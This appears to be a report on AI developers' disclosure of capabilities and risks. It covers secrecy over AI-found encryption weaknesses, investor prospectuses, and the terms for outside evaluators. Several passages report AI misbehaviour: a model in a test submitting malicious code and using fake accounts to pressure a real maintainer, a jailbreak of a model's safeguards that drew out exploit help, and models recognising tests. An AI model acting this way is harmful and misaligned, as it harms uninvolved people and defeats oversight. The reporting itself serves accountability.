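Anthropic has been similarly open about weaknesses with no practical use. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical attacks on two post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Because the papers were public, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and a group of independent cryptographers could assess them within days. They concluded that no realistic computer could carry out the attacks, according to ITPro's *Anthropic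 research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on 5 December were much harder to handle, because they concern encryption that people use now. In the joint statement, which OpenAI also published, the companies withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of their discoveries. They told people to move to the post-quantum standards and promised to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

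The companies had told the US government well before that. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been warning the National Security Agency (NSA) since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, but it is unclear whether they all did.

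On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that, after consulting tech companies, they saw no immediate and widespread threat to encryption, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Readers can't check this claim and have to rely on officials who know more. The agencies had learned of the discoveries from the companies that made them, so the statement was only partly an independent check. An assessment by outside cryptographers who had seen the evidence would have been worth more.

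### What the silence cost

There is a strong case for keeping the encryption weaknesses secret. Naming an algorithm would tell hostile governments where to concentrate their efforts, and even announcing that a weakness exists would help them a little, because people search harder for something they know is there. VandeHei reports that American officials feared China might steal the work.

But in late November a rumour spread on social media that an AI company had broken RSA-2048, which protects much of online banking, and Elon Musk said he had heard it too. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency looked into the claims. According to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026), Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity companies' shares soared. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact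 as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reports that Ciaran Martin, a former British cybersecurity official, called the situation "a clown show" and blamed the companies' silence.

When the NSA did issue a warning on 2 December, some companies knew more than others. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" but couldn't give all the details, according to Arab News. A regional hospital planning its budget had only his statement that it was "a big deal".

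The delay also matters because the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Britain's timetable gives organisations until 2031 to move their most important systems to new encryption. If a hospital finishes in 2031 and its records must stay private for ten years, it is relying on today's encryption until 2041. Each month of delayed disclosure may add another month of records that someone can eventually read.

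Hugging Face chief executive Clement Delangue argued that defenders need more openness to adapt, and called it "kind of like insane" that two companies could create such a risk (News, *Hugging Face CEO calls AI encryption warning risky, scary*, 2026). Publishing the attacks would go too far, since an attacker might need only weeks to use them, while defenders need years to replace encryption. An earlier warning to start replacing it would have addressed most of his complaint.

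The companies have withheld the dates, so it is hard to say how much earlier the warning should have come. The public needs to know the month in which each company told the government to judge the companies' claim that they reported "promptly". Attackers would learn very little from the month, though they might learn something from an exact timeline about how difficult the discovery was.

Governments can also keep too much secret. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers volunteer their models for federal security checks up to a month before release, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the standards are confidential and that neither the government nor the developers have to publish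 the results or say which companies took part. VandeHei, who reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of the cooperation on encryption.

Kolt and colleagues want the officials who receive such reports to be competent, able to keep secrets and independent. The NSA easily meets the first two conditions. Its independence is more doubtful, because it also breaks codes and might prefer that some weaknesses go unfixed. The agency could publish how many models it had checked and how many it had delayed without revealing what any of them could do.

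The public can also get a distorted account of secret tests. In June Senator Mark Warner said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An anonymous official then told the Associated Press that the model had identified some weaknesses within hours, but that this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. Anthropic and the NSA declined to comment, so the public had little basis for judging which account was right.

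### Credit and proof

A company that announces a discovery should also explain how others can check it and who did the work. Some results are easy to check. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Anthropic's result on AES is a subtler speed-up that takes more work to check.

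Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, can help verify such results. Human experts still have to confirm that the statement proved in Lean means what the company says it means.

A mathematical result can also sound more dangerous than it is. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes a paper in which Cogentic, Google's system of AI agents, presents a proof of a new limit on the time needed to factor a number *N* into primes, the problem behind RSA encryption. Ignoring smaller terms, the previous limit, from 1992, grows as e raised to the power (ln *N*)^(1/2) × (ln ln *N*)^(1/2), while the new one grows as e raised to the power 105 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3).

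The new limit is better for enormous numbers because it has a smaller power of ln *N*, but the 105 makes it far worse for ordinary ones. For a 2048-bit key, the old formula gives about 10^44 steps and the new one about 10^1,921. The new limit is lower only for numbers longer than about 60 trillion bits. Google could therefore safely publish the full proof, but a sentence explaining this would have been useful to Bitcoin owners at the time.

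Google clearly stated that its researchers built the system and gave it an initial instruction, and that the system produced the proof and the Lean version without further help. However, Google postponed publishing the Lean files, so in November outsiders could read the proof but couldn't yet run the check themselves.

News reports can easily omit such details. The Straits Times attributes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers, to a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude. It attributes the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, to OpenAI. Neither description includes how people and the model divided the work or which earlier results they built on.

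Lean can't show whether a company has credited earlier work, because a proof is equally valid whoever had the idea. Leaving that work out would be unfair to the mathematicians who did it, and it would make the model look more capable than it is, because readers couldn't tell how much of the result was its own. A government would have the same difficulty judging what a similar model could do for an attacker.

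The example company could attach a short statement of credit to every research result. It would list the earlier work the result depends on, what people contributed, how many attempts the model made and what they cost. The company should ask a specialist in the field to read the statement before publication, since its own staff may not recognise an idea the model picked up in training.

Crediting earlier work can conflict with secrecy. If the company found a weakness in encryption by extending a particular paper, citing that paper would show attackers where to begin. The company could instead write the full credit statement at once, publish only its hash, and release the statement with the method. The paper's authors would have to wait, perhaps for years, but the company could not quietly leave them out.

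## Reporting AI capabilities and risks to investors

A developer that sells shares to the public must disclose information to investors that it could previously keep private. Anthropic published a prospectus describing its business and its risks before its shares began trading in November 2026. OpenAI is still unlisted, so it doesn't have to publish regular financial reports, but American law against defrauding investors applies to private companies too.

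### What makes information material

American securities law depends heavily on whether information is material. The Supreme Court has held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. When an event may never happen, courts weigh its probability against its magnitude, as Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) explain in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council.

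A company must disclose a material fact when a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator, requires it, or when omitting the fact would make the company's other statements misleading. Otherwise, it doesn't have to disclose the fact as soon as it learns of it. The SEC requires a prospectus before the first public sale of shares, then quarterly and annual reports, and a short notice called an 8-K within four business days of certain important events.

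Three other sets of standards cover sustainability, which includes a company's effects on society. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) writes standards for investors, which bind companies only where a government adopts them, and the US has not. The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes voluntary standards for a wider audience. The EU's standards are compulsory for the companies they cover and are written for both audiences, an approach called double materiality. The table applies the four tests to the risk that thieves copy the example company's model and use it to attack hospitals.

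| Rules | What counts as material | Would the company report the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | Whatever a reasonable investor would consider important | Only if it matters enough to shareholders |
| ISSB | Whatever could affect the company's cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital | Only if it could affect these |
| GRI | The company's most significant effects on people, the economy and the environment | Yes, because of the patients |
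| EU | Either kind of effect | Yes, on the patients' account alone |

According to Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), none of the three sustainability standards has a section on AI. A company has to decide for itself whether AI is a material subject and, if so, what to report about it.

The EU has also narrowed its rule. The original 2022 directive would have covered companies with as few as 250 employees, but after this year's changes it covers only those with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual revenue. The EU adopted shorter standards on 3 July, and they apply from the 2027 financial year. The narrower scope probably exempts far more of the businesses that use AI than of the large companies that develop it.

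Partnership on AI argues that the two kinds of materiality are connected, because a company that harms people will eventually lose money. That is often true, but shareholders can't lose more than they invested. If an attack with a stolen model did $500 billion of damage and the developer was worth $200 billion, shareholders would lose at most $200 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi jokes that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. A report written only for investors will therefore tend to understate the worst risks, even if everyone who works on it is honest.

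### What companies report

In 2025, Partnership on AI reviewed more than 200 formal reports and policies from 25 technology companies and 25 others. Of these companies, 84% described the risk of breaking laws on technology and 80% the risk of hacking, data loss or system failure. Only three (6%) covered AI's effects on national or global security. These figures are generous, because the reviewers checked whether a company mentioned a subject without grading how well, and gave credit in borderline cases. The reviewers also found that the reports lacked numbers and did not cover the risks of specific models. The example company's main risk comes from one specific model, so it could leave that risk out and still follow normal practice.

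Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K notices that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. They used a small OpenAI model to sort the notices by tone. Of the 7,440 it could classify, 4,952 (about two-thirds) were positive, 1,367 were negative and 1,121 were neutral. Most of the notices concerned commercial deals or financial results, and few mentioned safety.

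This is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks, because the form exists partly to announce deals and companies may have had few AI accidents large enough to report. Very large companies also file few of these notices. Amazon filed 14 and Alphabet 9 in almost three years, so their annual reports matter more. The brief cites two studies of annual reports. An analysis by the software company Arize AI found that 56% of the 500 largest American companies listed AI as a risk in their 2024 reports, and an academic study found such passages superficial.

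### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. It devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages at SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Some of the risks concern what its models can do and how little the company may know about it:

- Tests may miss abilities. Anthropic warned that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model, as The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes.
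- Models may recognise tests. In a draft, Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Wang and Soni (2026), two Reuters journalists, in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*.
- Models write much of the company's code and do some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes this passage and another in which the company doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe.

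Nolan calls the list perhaps the "wildest" from any company trying to go public. thezvi read the same document and thought that Anthropic had played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most safety problems as ordinary business matters. Both reactions are understandable, because no other company has told investors in quite this way that its product might threaten humanity, but none of the warnings above includes a probability. Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and an investor who took that estimate seriously would find the phrase "could pose" rather mild.

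The length of the list is weak evidence of Anthropic's candour. Lawyers encourage companies to list every risk they can think of, because a shareholder who has read a warning will find it harder to sue if the risk materialises. The State of AI, a newsletter, argues by contrast that a prospectus is more serious than an essay because the company is legally liable for what it contains. But that liability covers false statements and misleading omissions, and a vague warning is rarely false.

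Anthropic's prospectus was more cautious about safety commitments than the company's public remarks. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic still says it will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). These positions are compatible, since a company can delay its own unsafe model without slowing everyone else. But investors can't tell from them whether Anthropic would give up a quarter's sales for safety if a rival were about to overtake it.

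Wang and Soni report that the draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. The company had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. An annual figure, calculated the same way each time, would let shareholders see whether safety's share fell when money was short.

Anthropic was more specific about its disputes with the government. After the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using them, and the Pentagon labelled the company a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Investors can check these events in public records, unlike the warnings about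 models.

### A 5% chance of losing $3 billion

Suppose the example company is writing its own prospectus. Its stronger model now brings in $12 billion of its $20 billion annual revenue. Its staff estimate a 5% chance each year that a dangerous incident will take that model off the market for a quarter, which would cost $3 billion in sales.

The expected loss is the probability times the size of the loss: 0.05 × $3 billion = $150 million, or 0.75% of revenue. Accountants often use 5% as a rough first test of whether an amount matters, though the SEC warned in 1999 against relying on that alone. By the 5% test, the company could leave the risk out. But if the incident happened, it would cost 15% of revenue, three times the threshold.

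The average annual loss of $150 million is misleading because the company will never lose that amount in a single year. It will lose nothing in nineteen years out of twenty and $3 billion in the other. A rival that lost $150 million to fraud every year would have the same expected loss but could budget for it.

Suppose also that the company spends $18 billion a year, mostly on computing it has already agreed to buy. It makes a $2 billion profit in a normal year but loses $1 billion in a bad one, and it may then have to borrow just when lenders are most worried about it. The chance of at least one bad year in five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

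Fixed costs matter at real developers too. By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The amount due is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Anthropic also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it would survive one bad quarter, but a smaller developer with similar contracts might not.

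### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic lost its best model without any dangerous incident. It had announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus (Anthropic, 2026). On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national's access to two of its models, including access for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

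Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the cause. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic tested its older, weaker models and found they could do the same. It added a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

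The cost of the shutdown is unknown. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* points out that customers had used the models for only three days, too short a time to become dependent on them. A crypto contract that tracked Anthropic's expected value fell by 3.7%, according to Bitcoinist's *Anthropic Pre-IPO Market Falls After US Directive Forces Model Shutdown*, but such contracts are a poor guide to what large investors think.

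FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), from that month, compares estimates made before and after the order of what Anthropic would be worth 90 days after listing. The middle estimate rose slightly, from $1.05 trillion to $1.09 trillion, because investors had just paid a high price for SpaceX. The low estimate, set so that the forecaster saw a one-in-ten chance of a lower value, fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. The chance that Anthropic would list before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%. Someone who read only the middle estimate would have missed both declines and concluded that losing the flagship model slightly helped Anthropic.

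These are one forecaster's estimates, and the bad outcomes did not happen, since Anthropic listed about a month earlier than the middle forecast. The company still had good reason to disclose the episode. In its prospectus, it described the order and warned investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

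The example company should therefore reconsider its 5% estimate. Staff estimated the chance of a dangerous incident, but a government might suspend a model over a reported weakness before anyone is harmed. The true chance of losing a quarter's sales could be 10%, which would double the expected loss to $300 million, though the loss if it happened would still be $3 billion. Nobody has enough past cases to estimate the probability reliably, so the prospectus should rely on numbers the company knows. The company could disclose that one model earns 60% of its revenue, that this model scored above its own threshold for hacking ability, and that most of the company's costs would continue if sales stopped.

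### Exaggerated claims

The company would also have to avoid describing something that has already happened as a possibility. Its engineers used the stronger model without the precautions for nine days, so a prospectus warning that staff "could" fail to follow the safety framework would be literally true but misleading. In October 2024 Unisys, a technology services company, agreed to pay a $4 million penalty after the SEC found that it had described hacking as a hypothetical risk even though it knew about two intrusions.

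The better-known offence is "AI washing", or exaggerating a company's use of AI or what its AI can do. In March 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for such false claims. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines were doing it.

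Investors are also suing. Strauss and colleagues count 7 securities class actions over AI claims in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 before their October brief. They describe the rise as close to exponential, but three counts are weak evidence for that.

Frontier developers have less reason to claim abilities their models lack, since anyone can try a released model. False claims about safety are harder to catch because outsiders can't see whether a company follows its own safety rules. If the example company told investors that nobody uses a model above the threshold until the precautions are in place, its own access log would show that the statement was false. Consumer law separately covers misleading customers about safety.

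### Proposals for better reports

Partnership on AI's draft recommendations, published in July 2026, list questions for companies about governance, strategy, the management of risks and effects, and measurement. They create no new duties, and they advise companies to leave out immaterial information because long reports can bury the important facts. Some of the questions would be awkward for a developer, such as what share of revenue comes from high-risk uses and which thresholds trigger the board's attention or public disclosure. To answer the second question honestly, the example company would have to explain why its board did not hear about the nine days when they happened.

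In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee proposed that the SEC have companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it and, where material, report how using AI affects their operations and customers. These disclosures would help an investor in a bank that has replaced its call centre with AI more than an investor in a frontier AI developer, where the main risk comes from what the product can do.

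Strauss and colleagues also propose that the SEC issue guidance on which AI events are material, add an AI item to the 8-K and an AI section to the annual report, and prosecute false claims. They want Congress to reverse the 2012 changes that let large companies stay private for longer. Before those changes, a company generally had to start reporting publicly once it had 500 shareholders. The limit is now 2,000, and many employees are not counted.

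Their model is the SEC's 2023 rule on hacking, which requires companies to report a material breach within four business days of deciding that it is material. They think that the rule has made reports faster and easier to compare, and that companies coped easily because the SEC had issued guidance 12 years earlier.

Paul Atkins, the chair of the SEC, argues that companies should disclose what a reasonable investor would care about and otherwise "stick to business". In his view, the existing test already covers AI, and a special rule for each new technology would lead lawyers to write more boilerplate. A bad rule could do that, and the 93 pages from Anthropic suggest that investors already get plenty of text. But SEC staff have repeatedly had to write to companies asking for more detail about AI, so the general test doesn't seem to produce specific disclosures on its own. Guidance with examples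 would be a modest way to get them. It would cost companies little, and the SEC could revise it more easily than a rule.

Strauss and colleagues deliberately tie their proposals to AI's effects on a company's business rather than to "abstract" capabilities. That may satisfy an investor, but under their proposed 8-K item the example company would not have to report that a model had crossed its threshold, or that staff had used it without precautions, because neither event affected customers or earnings. The company might have to report raising the threshold from 50 to 70, since the brief lists "impactful changes to safety guardrails" among possible material events.

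### Shareholder votes

Shareholders who want more information can also propose a resolution asking for it. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI and on any ethical guidelines they follow. About 37% of the votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix were in favor. Both resolutions failed, and neither would have bound the board if it had passed. Still, when more than a third of the votes go against a board, it usually wants to talk to the large shareholders who cast them.

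Such pressure is weaker where founders control the votes. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and at least some of Amazon's and Google's shares in the company carry no votes, as thezvi explains. If a resolution there requesting an annual figure on safety spending won 20% of all votes despite the founders' opposition, it would look like a heavy defeat. But only 49.9% of the votes belong to anyone else, so about 40% of those votes would have supported it. Companies with controlling founders could publish the level of support among other voters alongside the overall result, and the only drawback for them would be some embarrassment.

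## Having outsiders check the company's claims

Nearly everything in a system card or a prospectus comes from the company that wrote it. An external evaluator is an organisation outside the company that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Six developers promised President Trump in September 2026 that they would bring in outside auditors, but they kept control of the terms. Five questions help to judge those terms:

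1. **Who pays?** An evaluator that needs the company's money has a reason to please the company.
2. **Who chooses the checker?** A company can pick a friendly evaluator or keep out an awkward one.
3. **What may the checker see?** An evaluator with access only to the released model can't find out what staff do with an unreleased one.
4. **Who may edit the report?** A company can change what readers conclude by removing the evidence.
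5. **Who must act on it?** A company can publish a critical report and carry on as before.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four things that Anthropic thinks evaluators need: expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish. None of these conditions obliges anyone to act on the evaluators' findings.

### Money and choice

METR is funded by donations and takes no fee for its evaluations, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In August 2026 METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Companies do give it free access to their models. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is taking no payment from OpenAI for its work there, though OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks. Evaluators can hardly avoid this kind of help, since no developer will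 let them take an unreleased model away to test. But access can influence them much as a fee would, because a company can refuse it next time.

Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture but says pooled or government funding would be better. That admission is candid, but the payment fits badly with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in AI's reputation.

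On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The company chose all four and must approve each member of Transluce's team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable, since a researcher about to join a rival shouldn't see OpenAI's training methods. But it could also use this power to exclude a persistent critic, so someone outside management should hear its reasons for any refusal.

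Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is the least convincing outside check of the four. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour.

### What evaluators may see

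External evaluators often get limited time, information and access to a model, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Sam Altman was more specific in September, when he promised evaluators "employee-like access".

The table compares the main arrangements. Their terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, with some details from thezvi.

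| Evaluator | Access | Redaction | Delay | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** (six people) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Narrow categories fixed in advance | No such right reported | Anthropic cannot veto it |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve the text | Until Anthropic approves | Only with approval |
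| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** (six people, four months) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | OpenAI can ask for one | Two reports |
| **METR at OpenAI** | Models and records from one large training run | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for one | Publishes independently |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** (six weeks) | A few models and selected tests of how they behave | Intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI can ask for one | Nothing about models that only staff use |
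| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | Internal models during training | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for one | Publishes some findings |

Anthropic's terms for METR come closest to what Altman promised. Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not employee-like. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

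OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to more people, but a worried employee might well keep quiet, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over contact with outside organisations. All three have called the November terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

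Companies have secrets to protect, and they fear that evaluators could take them to rivals. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August, although it believes that nobody reached sensitive information. The risk of leaks is a good reason to make evaluators work on company laptops inside the building, but a weaker reason to hide internal messages from evaluators who already work that way.

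Even with good access, six people may be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a team this size will use most of its capacity keeping up with the documents.

How far that is true depends on what the evaluators are looking for. Suppose the example company's log contains 10,000 sessions in which staff used the stronger model, and 20 of them broke the rules. If the evaluators read 200 sessions at random, each of those 20 has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 1,400 sessions, which six people could do in under two weeks at 15 minutes per session.

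If only one of the 10,000 sessions was bad, six people would have to read 9,500 of them to have the same 95% chance of finding it, which would take about ten weeks. A team that size can therefore detect a repeated problem fairly quickly, but could easily miss a single disaster. The calculation assumes that the evaluator picks the sessions. If the company picks them, the chance could be zero.

AI can speed up outside investigators' reading, but it is not yet reliable enough. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site at OpenAI and handed much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of them later wrote that the agents' results were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

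### Who may edit the report

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. In a separate review of Anthropic, published on 5 November, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" the acceleration.

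Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Readers therefore know that the company's own report was too reassuring, but not by how much. A rough range might have shown them without revealing the causes.

Small edits to an outside review also matter. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests of gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released. The review originally compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft to show how the company had responded to METR's request for clearer criteria on thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR did so and said its conclusions hadn't changed.

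Redactions can do less damage if evaluators are free to describe what a company made them leave out. METR can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions, and Apollo and Transluce can explain how OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions. These evaluators have more freedom than those who reviewed OpenAI's systems last summer, as described in Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. In that review, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers had no independent right to disclose the redactions.

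A more unusual restriction in Apollo's terms lets it publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI against gossip, but it also gives the company a say over testimony about itself. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is fair when a finding would help attackers, but it needs a fixed limit. New models have recently come out every four to six weeks, so two or three could be released during a three-month delay.

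### Who must act

Under its published terms, Transluce will send its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee can therefore act on findings that the public never sees, although the terms do not require it to.

METR's main power at Anthropic is publicity. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the largest banks. But those examiners belong to public agencies that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish a report recommending that Anthropic do so.

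Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Findings can influence a company even when it has no formal duty to act on them. In 2026 METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI then changed its practice, although the reviewers had not verified the changes. This is a good sign, but OpenAI had good reason to fix those problems anyway. A better test would be a finding that led the company to cancel a release.

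Government institutes are financially independent of AI developers because taxpayers fund them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. The American centre found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. But a developer can withdraw from these agreements, and the current American testing scheme doesn't require anyone to publish results.

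Governments can also force a company to act. In June, a government order took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 offline with very little explanation. METR, by contrast, can explain a problem at length but cannot impose consequences.

### When a test reaches a stranger

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test on Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm had resulted.

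When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. When asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Responsibility is harder to assign here than in the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI was both the developer and the tester. The institute had the most direct control because it ran the test with a live connection, but Anthropic had trained a model that would deceive a stranger. The institute could have blamed the model and Anthropic the test, but to their credit, both published investigations. The maintainer, however, had not agreed to any of this and had no say in either investigation.

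The international standards on business conduct don't help much, because they are written for companies and the institute is part of a government. It answers to ministers and, through them, to Parliament, so a software maintainer dealing with a suspicious contribution has little direct way to hold it to account.

Evaluators could avoid the problem by testing only on closed networks, but the tests would be less realistic. A model might behave differently on a simulated internet, and testers especially want to know whether it would attack a real person. A simulation would still have been the better choice here, because an attack on a simulated maintainer harms nobody.

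The example company should set out each side's responsibilities in its contract before it hands over the stronger model. Whoever controls the test network should be responsible for keeping the model inside it, and the company should be responsible for telling the evaluator about anything alarming the model did in earlier tests. If the model reaches a third party anyway, the evaluator should warn them within 24 hours and the company should pay for repairs, whoever was at fault. The company can dispute the bill with the evaluator afterwards. A small non-profit evaluator could not afford to repair a hospital's network, and would probably stop testing dangerous models if it had to.

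### Grading from public evidence

Outsiders can also judge companies without their permission. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas.

| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
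| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

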